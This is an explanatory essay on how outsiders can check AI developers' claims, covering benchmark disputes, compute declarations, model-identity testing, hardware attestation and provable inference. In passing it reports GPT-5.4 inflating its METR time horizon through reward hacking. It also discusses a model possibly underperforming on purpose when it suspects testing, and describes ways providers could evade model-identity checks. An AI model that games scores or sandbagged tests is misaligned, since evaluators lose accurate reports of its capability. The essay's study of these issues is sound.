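Outsiders can rerun an AI benchmark, unlike a nuclear test, whose size they have to estimate from the waves it sends out. But they need the same model and the same questions, and they often have neither. In April 2025, outsiders checked two prominent AI scores and got much worse results than the companies had announced. Both times, they tested a different version of the model from the one the company had used.

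### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Mathematicians wrote new problems for the set because models can sometimes answer published ones from memory.

In December 2024 OpenAI presented its o3 model. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that every model on the market scored below 2% and that o3 could get "over 25%" in "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, for example to reason for longer or to make many attempts and pick the most common answer. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch ran its own test and got about 10% (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

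OpenAI changed o3 between the December demo and its release. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, quoted by Candid.Technology, said the company had optimized the released model for cost and everyday usefulness, so its results could differ from those of the demo. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier version on another benchmark, also described the released o3 as a different model.

The computing budgets probably differed too. Epoch AI limits how many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) a model can use on each problem. In November 2025 it raised the limit tenfold, to a million, because models were increasingly running out. The increase implies a limit of about 100,000 when Epoch tested o3. Epoch says OpenAI may also have used a better scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work.

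OpenAI may also have used an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. If the larger set contains nearly all of the smaller one, this difference can't explain the whole gap in scores. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers, while 10% on 290 means 29. Even if all 29 were among the older problems, the released o3 would have scored only 16% on them.

OpenAI's figure was probably true of the system it tested. According to BusinessGhana, the results OpenAI published in December included a lower score that matched Epoch's later one, but Chen quoted the higher score on the livestream. A customer who expected that performance from the released model would not have got it.

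OpenAI also reported a higher score than Epoch for a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt with the help of a programming tool, while Epoch measured 11%. Epoch suspected that the scaffold, computing or problems differed, but added "We lack full insight into their methods", as quoted in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

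### Who owned the questions

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known these details. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

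OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but The Decoder reports that the agreement was only verbal. The low score in April is some evidence that the company kept its word. If o3 had memorized the solutions, the released version should have done well on Epoch's test, since OpenAI had the answers to most of the questions. However, the released version was not the one that scored 25%, which weakens this evidence.

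OpenAI does not have the solutions to 50 of the problems, and these provide a better check. A model that had trained on the other solutions should do noticeably worse on those 50. But the sample is so small that only a large difference would stand out. A model that can solve a quarter of such problems would get 12 or 13 right on average, and could easily get 9 or 16 by luck. OpenAI also receives the text of the 50 problems and could in principle have somebody solve them.

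### Llama 4 on LMArena

On LMArena, a public website also known as Chatbot Arena, users type in a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. On the usual scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Here a and b are the ratings of models A and B. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes.

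On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second on LMArena, or fifth when LMArena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, according to The Decoder. LMArena then added the downloadable version. It ranked 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

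LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's matchups so that readers could judge the answers. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, it said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customized model, optimized for what people like. But Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules at the time did not specifically forbid customized entries. Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, though it had not mentioned that the score didn't apply to the model it was giving away.

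Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times months later that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to found a startup and was openly critical of Meta, but his statement about using different models fits what LMArena had already found.

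### The best of 27 attempts

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private models on the leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4 before choosing one, and that Google had tested 10. Companies could see how each version scored and did not have to publish the scores of those they dropped. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete with Meta's and Google's on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this.

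Publishing only the best score inflates the result even when every version is equally good. Suppose each measured rating is the true rating plus a random error with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of two ratings is then 0.56σ too high, the best of ten 1.54σ, and the best of 27 about 2σ. LMArena's ratings for new models often have a margin of error of about ±20 points, so σ is about 10. The best of 27 identical models would therefore look about 20 points better than it is.

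Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by secretly submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One got a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, and four other companies' models or versions ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company still benefits from the noise if it can publish the higher score and drop the lower one.

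The two sides also disagree about how much a model's rating benefits from testing several versions. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best rating by about 50 points, but their summary of it gives about 100 points for only 10 versions. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of ratings arbitrarily. It estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that this disappears as new users vote on the model.

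Much of this disagreement is about what to count, since the versions in the simulation differ in real quality, while LMArena counts only gains from luck. Picking the version that people really prefer is ordinary product development, as long as the company then releases that version. Luck can't explain most of Llama 4's fall from second to 32nd place, since the identical Cohere models were 17 points but only four places apart. The main cause was probably that Meta tuned one model for the voters and released another.

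LMArena says it lets all developers test as many versions as it has room for, and that its rules on unreleased models have been public since March 2024. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the model's score "provisional" until 2,000 people had voted on the model after its release. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first replies didn't address the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide the bad results. The provisional label addresses lucky scores, but readers still don't learn how the other 26 versions did.

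### How many claims a reader can check

The disputes over o3 and Llama 4 are unusual mainly for the attention they got. About half of the results that Reuel and colleagues could compare across organizations disagreed, and nobody has tried to reproduce the results behind most claims.

*From Claim to Check*, a study by Chaudhury presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined how many of AI developers' claims an outsider could reproduce. It graded 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers on six fields, using only the information the developer released with each claim. Just 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to something needed to repeat the evaluation.

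A developer can fix ambiguous wording and incomplete procedures by writing more carefully. Missing access is harder to fix, because the developer may have good reasons to keep a test private, as Epoch did with FrontierMath. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and its sample of 61 claims is small. Even if the claims had been selected at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 32%. A claim that fails the audit's test may still be true.

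Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* used a larger sample and a more lenient question. Of 412 claims in 68 model cards and 24 reports from the evaluation project HELM, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% had no support. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsupported.

Some claims are wrong because they go beyond what the test measured. Stanford HAI, a research institute, advises policymakers to ask what somebody is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence links the two. For example, the FrontierMath benchmark requires a final answer, usually a number or a formula, that a computer can compare with the stored one. A high score shows that a model can find such answers, but mathematicians spend much of their time on proofs, which the benchmark does not grade.

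### How tests wear out

Even a carefully reported score means little if the benchmark is flawed. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real bugs from open-source software to fix and checks the fixes with automated tests. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

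The first fault, called contamination, raises scores, and faulty tests lower them. Suppose a model has memorized the solutions to a share m of the problems, and the tests reject every correct solution for another share b. If the model can solve a share p of the remaining problems, then:

score = m + (1 − m − b) × p

If, for illustration, m is 20% and b is 15%, a model that can solve 60% of the fair problems scores 59%. The score is close to the true rate only because the two faults nearly cancel out. A new model that can solve 90% of the fair problems scores only 78.5%, and no model can score above 85%. The benchmark therefore understates progress as models get good at the task.

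Developers can also train on questions similar to those in the test, without having seen the test. Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture that was 70% LMArena data, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble LMArena's leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters.

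Keeping the questions secret limits contamination, but it also means fewer people can spot mistakes. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes). Both of o3's scores came from the faulty version. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the corrections raised all models' scores and left their ranking mostly unchanged.

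Models can also become too good for a test. By June 2026 the best score on the hardest part of FrontierMath was 88%, which leaves about five of its 41 private problems unsolved. With so few left, the test can hardly distinguish a strong model from an even stronger one.

### What a checkable score has to state

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that outside testers' reports on AI models begin by stating what kind of claim they support. To find the most a model can do, testers should use a generous budget and the best available setup, which OpenAI calls the harness. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for all of them.

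Chen's announcement of o3 falls short of that advice. He compared o3's result, achieved with an "aggressive" computing budget, with scores of under 2% for the models already on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Listeners could not tell how much of the gap came from the model and how much from the budget.

According to the playbook, a report should then describe:

- the tasks, in enough detail to show what skill they test
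- the exact model, its reasoning setting, its tools and any safeguards
- the budget, including tokens, attempts, time and cost
- how the tester tried to get the best performance out of the model
- how the tester looked for cheating, contamination, refusals and broken problems

A model's token budget can greatly affect its score. When British government testers raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens in a cyberattack exercise, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as the model's performance at that budget, since a larger budget might have produced a higher score.

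Checking whether a model cheated matters just as much. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured in human working time. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

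A model might also do badly on purpose if it expects a high score to have consequences. The testing organization Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that good results might block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those runs, its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected its behavior was being tested. The good result is therefore less reassuring than if the model had suspected nothing.

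OpenAI has an interest in some of this advice. It asks outsiders to include a test of its models in Codex, its own coding tool, which should raise the models' scores. On a test of dangerous capabilities, though, a higher score hurts the company, and a weak setup would make the model look safer than it is. Other researchers have proposed similar lists. *Audit Cards* (2025), for example, calls for evaluators to publish a standard summary of each audit's context.

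Even a report that follows all of this advice may need the company's approval before publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessors sign confidentiality agreements and that OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI offers to pay all of them and says payment never depends on the results. But the contract terms it released define the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential, so a tester who got a lower score than OpenAI did could not publish it without written permission.

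Epoch was in a stronger position with o3 because it had the problems, the model was public, and its contract with OpenAI let it publish results for any model. It was similarly free to publish when xAI paid it to test Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement, and it published a score of 2% on the hardest FrontierMath problems. It also disclosed that technical errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems, most of which would have counted as wrong answers. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, its score would have been about 19%, so readers need that detail to interpret the 2%. Even with a report this open, readers still can't confirm which model was answering.

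### Proofs that anyone can check

In 2026 AI companies began to publish some claims that people can verify without relying on a trusted tester. They used AI to prove major mathematical theorems and released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An author writes out the definitions, the theorem and the proof, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anyone can download the files and run the check, and the result doesn't depend on the author's honesty, skill or financial interests.

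In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both came with versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A mathematician who distrusts both companies can therefore still rely on the theorem.

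The reader still has to compare the theorem in the file with the one in the announcement. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds. The proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Two months later, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026), the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved blowup with no outside force. A headline could describe both results in the same words, but the formal statements show the difference. The reader should also check the proof for unusual assumptions, which is possible because Lean can list the assumptions a theorem depends on.

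Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not how it was found. OpenAI's statement that about 10,000 AI agents found the September proof in 88 hours is therefore an ordinary self-reported claim. Credit is also in dispute. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. An outsider would need dated records from both companies to settle the dispute, which does not affect the proof's validity.

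*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) warns that technical verification can lead to misplaced trust, because dishonest developers can exploit what it leaves out. A Lean proof is about as strong as evidence gets, so people may also trust the claims a company makes alongside it. The proof shows that the company's system, possibly with human help, proved the theorem, but not how much help it had, how many other problems it failed to solve, or whether the company's next model is safe.

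### The cryptographic weaknesses

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) said that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish the methods, so outsiders can't check the discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

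Five days earlier, Anthropic had been much more open about a different cryptographic discovery. It published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of those newer standards, with proofs that anyone could check in Lean. One paper described a new attack. Because the paper was public, a panel of cryptographers could study the attack, and their *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that it did not break the standards but would probably improve.

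For the withheld findings, the public has to rely mainly on Britain's cybersecurity agency. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) that the agency confirmed the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. The agency has experts and no obvious reason to promote either company. But it heard about the discovery from the US government, which heard from the companies, so its confirmation may not be fully independent.

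There is also some indirect evidence that people with access to the details took them seriously. Both companies moved up their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, which takes work they would be unlikely to do just for an announcement. On December 2 the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. Outsiders still can't tell from this how bad the weaknesses are or how much of the work the models did, and both companies benefit if the public believes their unreleased models are extraordinarily capable.

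The case for secrecy is nonetheless strong. Cryptography is built into browsers, banking systems and devices that take years to replace, and an attacker could use a published method at once. Security researchers usually warn the people who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else, and the companies told the US government first. Even the name of an algorithm could help an attacker decide where to point an AI model. Most users lose little by not knowing the name, because the advice to move to the newer standards is the same either way.

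That argument gets weaker with time. If two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third company or a government may find them too, and might not announce them. Secrecy protects people only until then, and meanwhile independent cryptographers can't look for related flaws or tell whether the official reassurance is justified.

The companies could offer more evidence without publishing the methods. They could write up the findings and publish a cryptographic hash of the document, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the text. When they later released the document, anyone could confirm that they had the same text in December 2026. Until then, the hash would not show that the findings were correct.

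A better test would be for outsiders to set the companies a problem that should be impossible to solve if the algorithm were secure, such as forging a digital signature. Checking a forged signature takes a fraction of a second and reveals little about how the companies made it. But a public challenge would reveal which algorithm is weak, and the companies could only meet it if their attack is already practical to run. It may not be, since the companies say the threat is not immediate.

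## Declared training compute and the identity of the model tested

Companies often report how much computing power went into a model, usually as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Outsiders cannot watch the training, but companies sometimes publish enough detail for a reader to check the figure with a calculator.

### DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) at a cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek had reasons to understate both numbers, since low figures make a company look efficient and American export rules limited the chips it could buy.

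A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. (Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts.) Two of the six operations go into making a prediction, and four into working out how to improve it. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

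operations ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a top speed of about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, the chips could have done about 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in 2.788 million chip-hours. Training V3 took about a third of that. This is a normal rate for a large training run, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so DeepSeek's figure is plausible.

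The test is fairly loose, though. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast, and the rate is only 17% of that higher maximum. Even at the maximum, the training would have taken about 460,000 GPU-hours, so any lower figure would have been impossible. But if DeepSeek had claimed 1.4 million hours, half of what it actually reported, the result would still have looked plausible.

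The calculation also relies partly on what DeepSeek reports. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but only DeepSeek knows how many tokens and hours it used in training. The arithmetic shows that the published numbers are consistent with each other.

The reported cost of $5.576 million is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The report states that this figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. At an illustrative $30,000 each, the 2,048 chips in DeepSeek's cluster would cost about $61 million. The reported figure is roughly what it would cost to rent the chips for one successful run, so it isn't comparable to another company's research budget.

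### How outsiders overestimated Claude

The same arithmetic doesn't work for Anthropic's Claude models, because outsiders have to guess both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. On November 30, 2026, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the training compute of leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high.

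One of the people who had overestimated was Vladimir Nesov, who posts detailed estimates on the forum LessWrong. Nesov had worked backwards from what Anthropic charges for its Opus 4 models, using assumptions about its profit margin and how efficiently it runs its chips. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov revised the estimate. If N is the number of parameters in use for each token and r is the number of training tokens per parameter, then:

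operations ≈ 6 × N × (r × N) = 6rN²

Nesov's old guesses were 650 billion parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which give about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The new ones are 450 billion and 60, which give about 7 × 10²⁵, lower by a factor of about four. Cutting the number of parameters by less than a third roughly halves the estimate, because the formula squares that number. Using half as many tokens per parameter halves it again.

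The new guesses are not much better supported than the old ones, since Nesov chose them to fit Kaplan's statement, which gives only an upper limit for a group of unnamed models. Supermarket prices were so useful in Argentina because there were honest cases to calibrate them against, and outsiders still have no such cases for training compute. Kaplan's statement also covers only "most" models, and Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶.

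In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At DeepSeek's efficiency and $2 per GPU-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $170 million, and one of 10²⁷ about $1.7 billion. Anthropic could have paid for either run in a single quarter, so its spending also leaves the question open.

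Checking Kaplan's statement properly would require access to Anthropic's records. Even then, adding up the logged computing for a model would only show the minimum it used. Verifying a claim of "less than 10²⁶" also requires showing that the logs are complete, which is harder. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They could at least look for computing missing from the logs.

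In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more formal system. Each company would keep a database of all its computing, recording the chips, hours, user, model and purpose of every job, and auditors would check the totals it published. They warn that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic version, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

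That would be good enough to show how a company divides its computing between research and customers, which is the purpose of the proposal, but not to check a single training run. Anthropic is spending close to $40 billion a year, and 6% of that is $2.4 billion, which would pay for 14 runs of 10²⁶ operations on the figures above.

### Laws that depend on the count

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. Developers count their own operations, and those that want to avoid the rules have a reason to undercount.

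Anthropic's incentives are more complicated. A low compute count makes the company look efficient and could put some of its models outside the rules. But since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, and Kaplan's statement supports that request. Sacks objects that the lower threshold would impose costs on smaller developers.

凤凰网 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. If he is right, the current threshold already misses some of the most capable models. Such a developer would still need enormous computing power for experiments and for generating training data, but the laws do not count most of that.

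OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss would be easier to verify than training compute, because a checker with the model and a fixed set of texts could measure it directly.

Kaplan objects that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3. (Anthropic did not test all the models on the index under the same settings, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes.)

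Kaplan also argues that a company could easily make its loss look worse to stay within a limit, for example by changing how it ends the first stage of training. Customers never see the loss, so this would do the company almost no commercial harm, but to lower its capability score it would have to sell a worse product or lie. Kaplan is criticizing a rival's proposal, but this argument doesn't depend on private data.

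### Chips that record training

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training compute without relying on the developer's logs. The paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes a system with four main steps:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights at regular intervals.
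3. An inspector reads the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer has to match each one to a transcript.
4. The inspector re-runs parts of the transcript, to confirm that training one saved copy on the declared data really produces the next.

If everything matches, the inspector can add up the operations in the transcript. The sample of chips can be small, for the same reason that nuclear inspectors don't have to measure every container. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and used 1,000 of them for a secret run. An inspector who reads 300 random chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000, if they all still hold a fingerprint from that run. Re-running a small sample of the transcript can also be enough. If 5% of its segments are false, checking 59 random segments gives a 95% chance of catching at least one.

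Re-running the same training steps does not give exactly the same weights, because chips round their results and small differences in the order of operations add up. The inspector therefore has to allow some tolerance, which a cheat can exploit. Researchers have built fake transcripts that passed earlier versions of this test.

Reinforcement learning is also hard to distinguish from ordinary use, because much of it consists of generating practice answers. A chip doing this holds the same weights as one answering a customer, so the fingerprint would look the same, and an inspector would need other records to tell the two apart.

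*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to detect fake training transcripts. A model briefly does better on text it has just seen, so a checker can take a saved copy of the weights and test it on the data the developer says it used just before saving that copy. If the model does no better on that data than on similar text, the developer probably didn't use it.

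They also had the developer commit in advance to the random seed, a number that determines the "random" choices made during training. Otherwise a dishonest developer could start from weights it had secretly trained and claim they were random. In experiments, the methods caught all the attacks that other researchers had published. But the models were much smaller than today's, and a small amount of undeclared data would still be hard to detect.

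### Which model is answering

Even if an inspector verified every step of a model's training, customers might be using a different model. Customers normally reach a model through an API, which takes in a prompt and returns an answer. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) warns that a provider could save money by passing some prompts to a cheaper model. A company could also give safety testers one model and the public another.

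If the weights are public, a checker can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the API's. Two answers from the same model often differ, so the checker has to compare many of them. In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin described a method for this in *Model Equality Testing*. It uses a statistic of the following form:

D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the API, k scores how similar two answers are, and E is the average. If the API and the trusted copy run the same model, D should be close to zero. If answers from the same source have an average similarity of 0.60 and answers from different sources average 0.55, D is 0.10.

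Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial APIs for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had released. Some providers may have compressed the model to run faster or made a mistake in setting it up, so the mismatches don't prove cheating.

A provider can make swaps much harder to detect by swapping models only occasionally. If it sends one prompt in ten to a cheaper model, D becomes 100 times smaller, and the checker needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the swap. The provider could also recognize test prompts and always send those to the real model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and colleagues found that tests based only on the text of answers were weak against such tactics. If a model's weights are secret, outsiders have no trusted copy to compare it with and can only check whether its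 answers have changed over time.

### Signed statements from hardware

A chip can also provide evidence of what it is running, through attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip. When a program starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of it and uses the key to sign a statement containing the fingerprint and a random number from the checker. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old statement. The checker then confirms the signature with the manufacturer. If the program loads only one set of weights, the statement also identifies the model.

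Attestation slows the chip down only slightly, and some chips already on sale support it. But the checker has to trust the manufacturer, and a company or government that wants to cheat may be able to steal the key, because it has physical access to the machines in its own data center. In October 2025, researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted keys from Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. They also showed that it could undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips.

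### Proving an answer with mathematics

A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment, and attaches a proof to each answer. Anyone can then check that the committed model produced that answer, without seeing the weights.

Such proofs are useful only if checking them takes much less work than running the model. A simple example from the 1970s shows how this is possible. To check that two large tables of numbers, A and B, multiply to give C, a checker can pick a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. For tables with 5,000 rows and columns, each comparison takes less than a thousandth of the operations needed to multiply A by B. If C is wrong, each new random list will reveal the error at least half the time, so the chance of missing it in 20 tries is less than one in a million.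 Modern proof systems are far more complicated, but they also use random checks to avoid repeating the whole calculation.

Cryptographic proofs of inference have been difficult to use because providers take so long to generate them. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* cites one system that needed 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced a much faster prototype, FlashProve. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

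According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), the provider needs about 39 minutes to make the commitment, which covers about 16 million requests. A single high-end chip can prove about 110 tokens per second. Proofs for the longest requests it can handle are about 19 megabytes each, and an ordinary processor can check one in about 17 seconds.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving an answer still takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as producing it. A provider could reduce this by signing all its answers and then proving only a random sample chosen by the checker after the signing. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7% to 9% to the chip time. If the provider had used another model for 5% of its answers, 59 proofs would be enough for a 95% chance of catching it.

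The FlashProve prototype can handle only 1,024 tokens per request, enough for a short conversation. An AI agent may use hundreds of thousands of tokens on one task, and Epoch AI now allows a million for each FrontierMath problem. FlashProve therefore could not have confirmed which version of o3 was solving those problems.

The software could also contain mistakes. The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, meaning that a false claim has almost no chance of passing. But Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the code people run all describe the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand. Anyone can do this because Anthropic released the code, which matters when a company builds the tool for checking its own claims.

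Even a perfect proof would show only that an answer came from the committed weights. For a safety test to apply to the public model, the testers have to record the commitment of the model they tested, and customers have to check their answers against that commitment. LMArena's voters could have used such proofs to confirm that the Maverick they were rating was not the one Meta had released publicly. The proof would not show how much compute went into training the weights.

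### Checking an international agreement

If countries agreed to limit training compute, each would want to know whether the others were complying. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check, grouped by how much cooperation they need. Inspectors could visit data centers, chip factories and AI companies if the country let them in. With chip manufacturers' help, countries could also use chips that report their location or raise an alert when used for a banned purpose.

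Five of the methods need little or no permission from the suspected country, but each has a weakness:

| Method | What it might reveal | How a country could avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites | Cooling equipment and heat | Build underground or pump the heat into a lake or the sea |
| Power data | Unusually high electricity use | Put the data center inside a power plant |
| Customs records | Large imports of AI chips | Make chips at home or use older ones |
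| Financial records | Large purchases of hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites or projects | Keep the staff small and restrict their contacts |

Power data is most useful for detecting large, fast projects. At DeepSeek's efficiency, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 85 million GPU-hours. To finish in 90 days, a country would need about 39,000 chips like DeepSeek's. Assuming each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the site would draw about 55 megawatts, as much as a small city. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would need only about 3 megawatts, which could easily be hidden in a large factory's power use.

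*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A country that defeated one layer could still be caught by another.

Using several layers can greatly reduce the chance of missing a violation. If each of six independent layers had a 30% chance of missing one, all six would miss it about 0.07% of the time. But three of the layers depend on monitored chips, so they cannot detect a secret data center full of unmonitored ones. The chance that the other three would all miss that data center is 2.7%, and a country good at keeping secrets might defeat all three in the same way.

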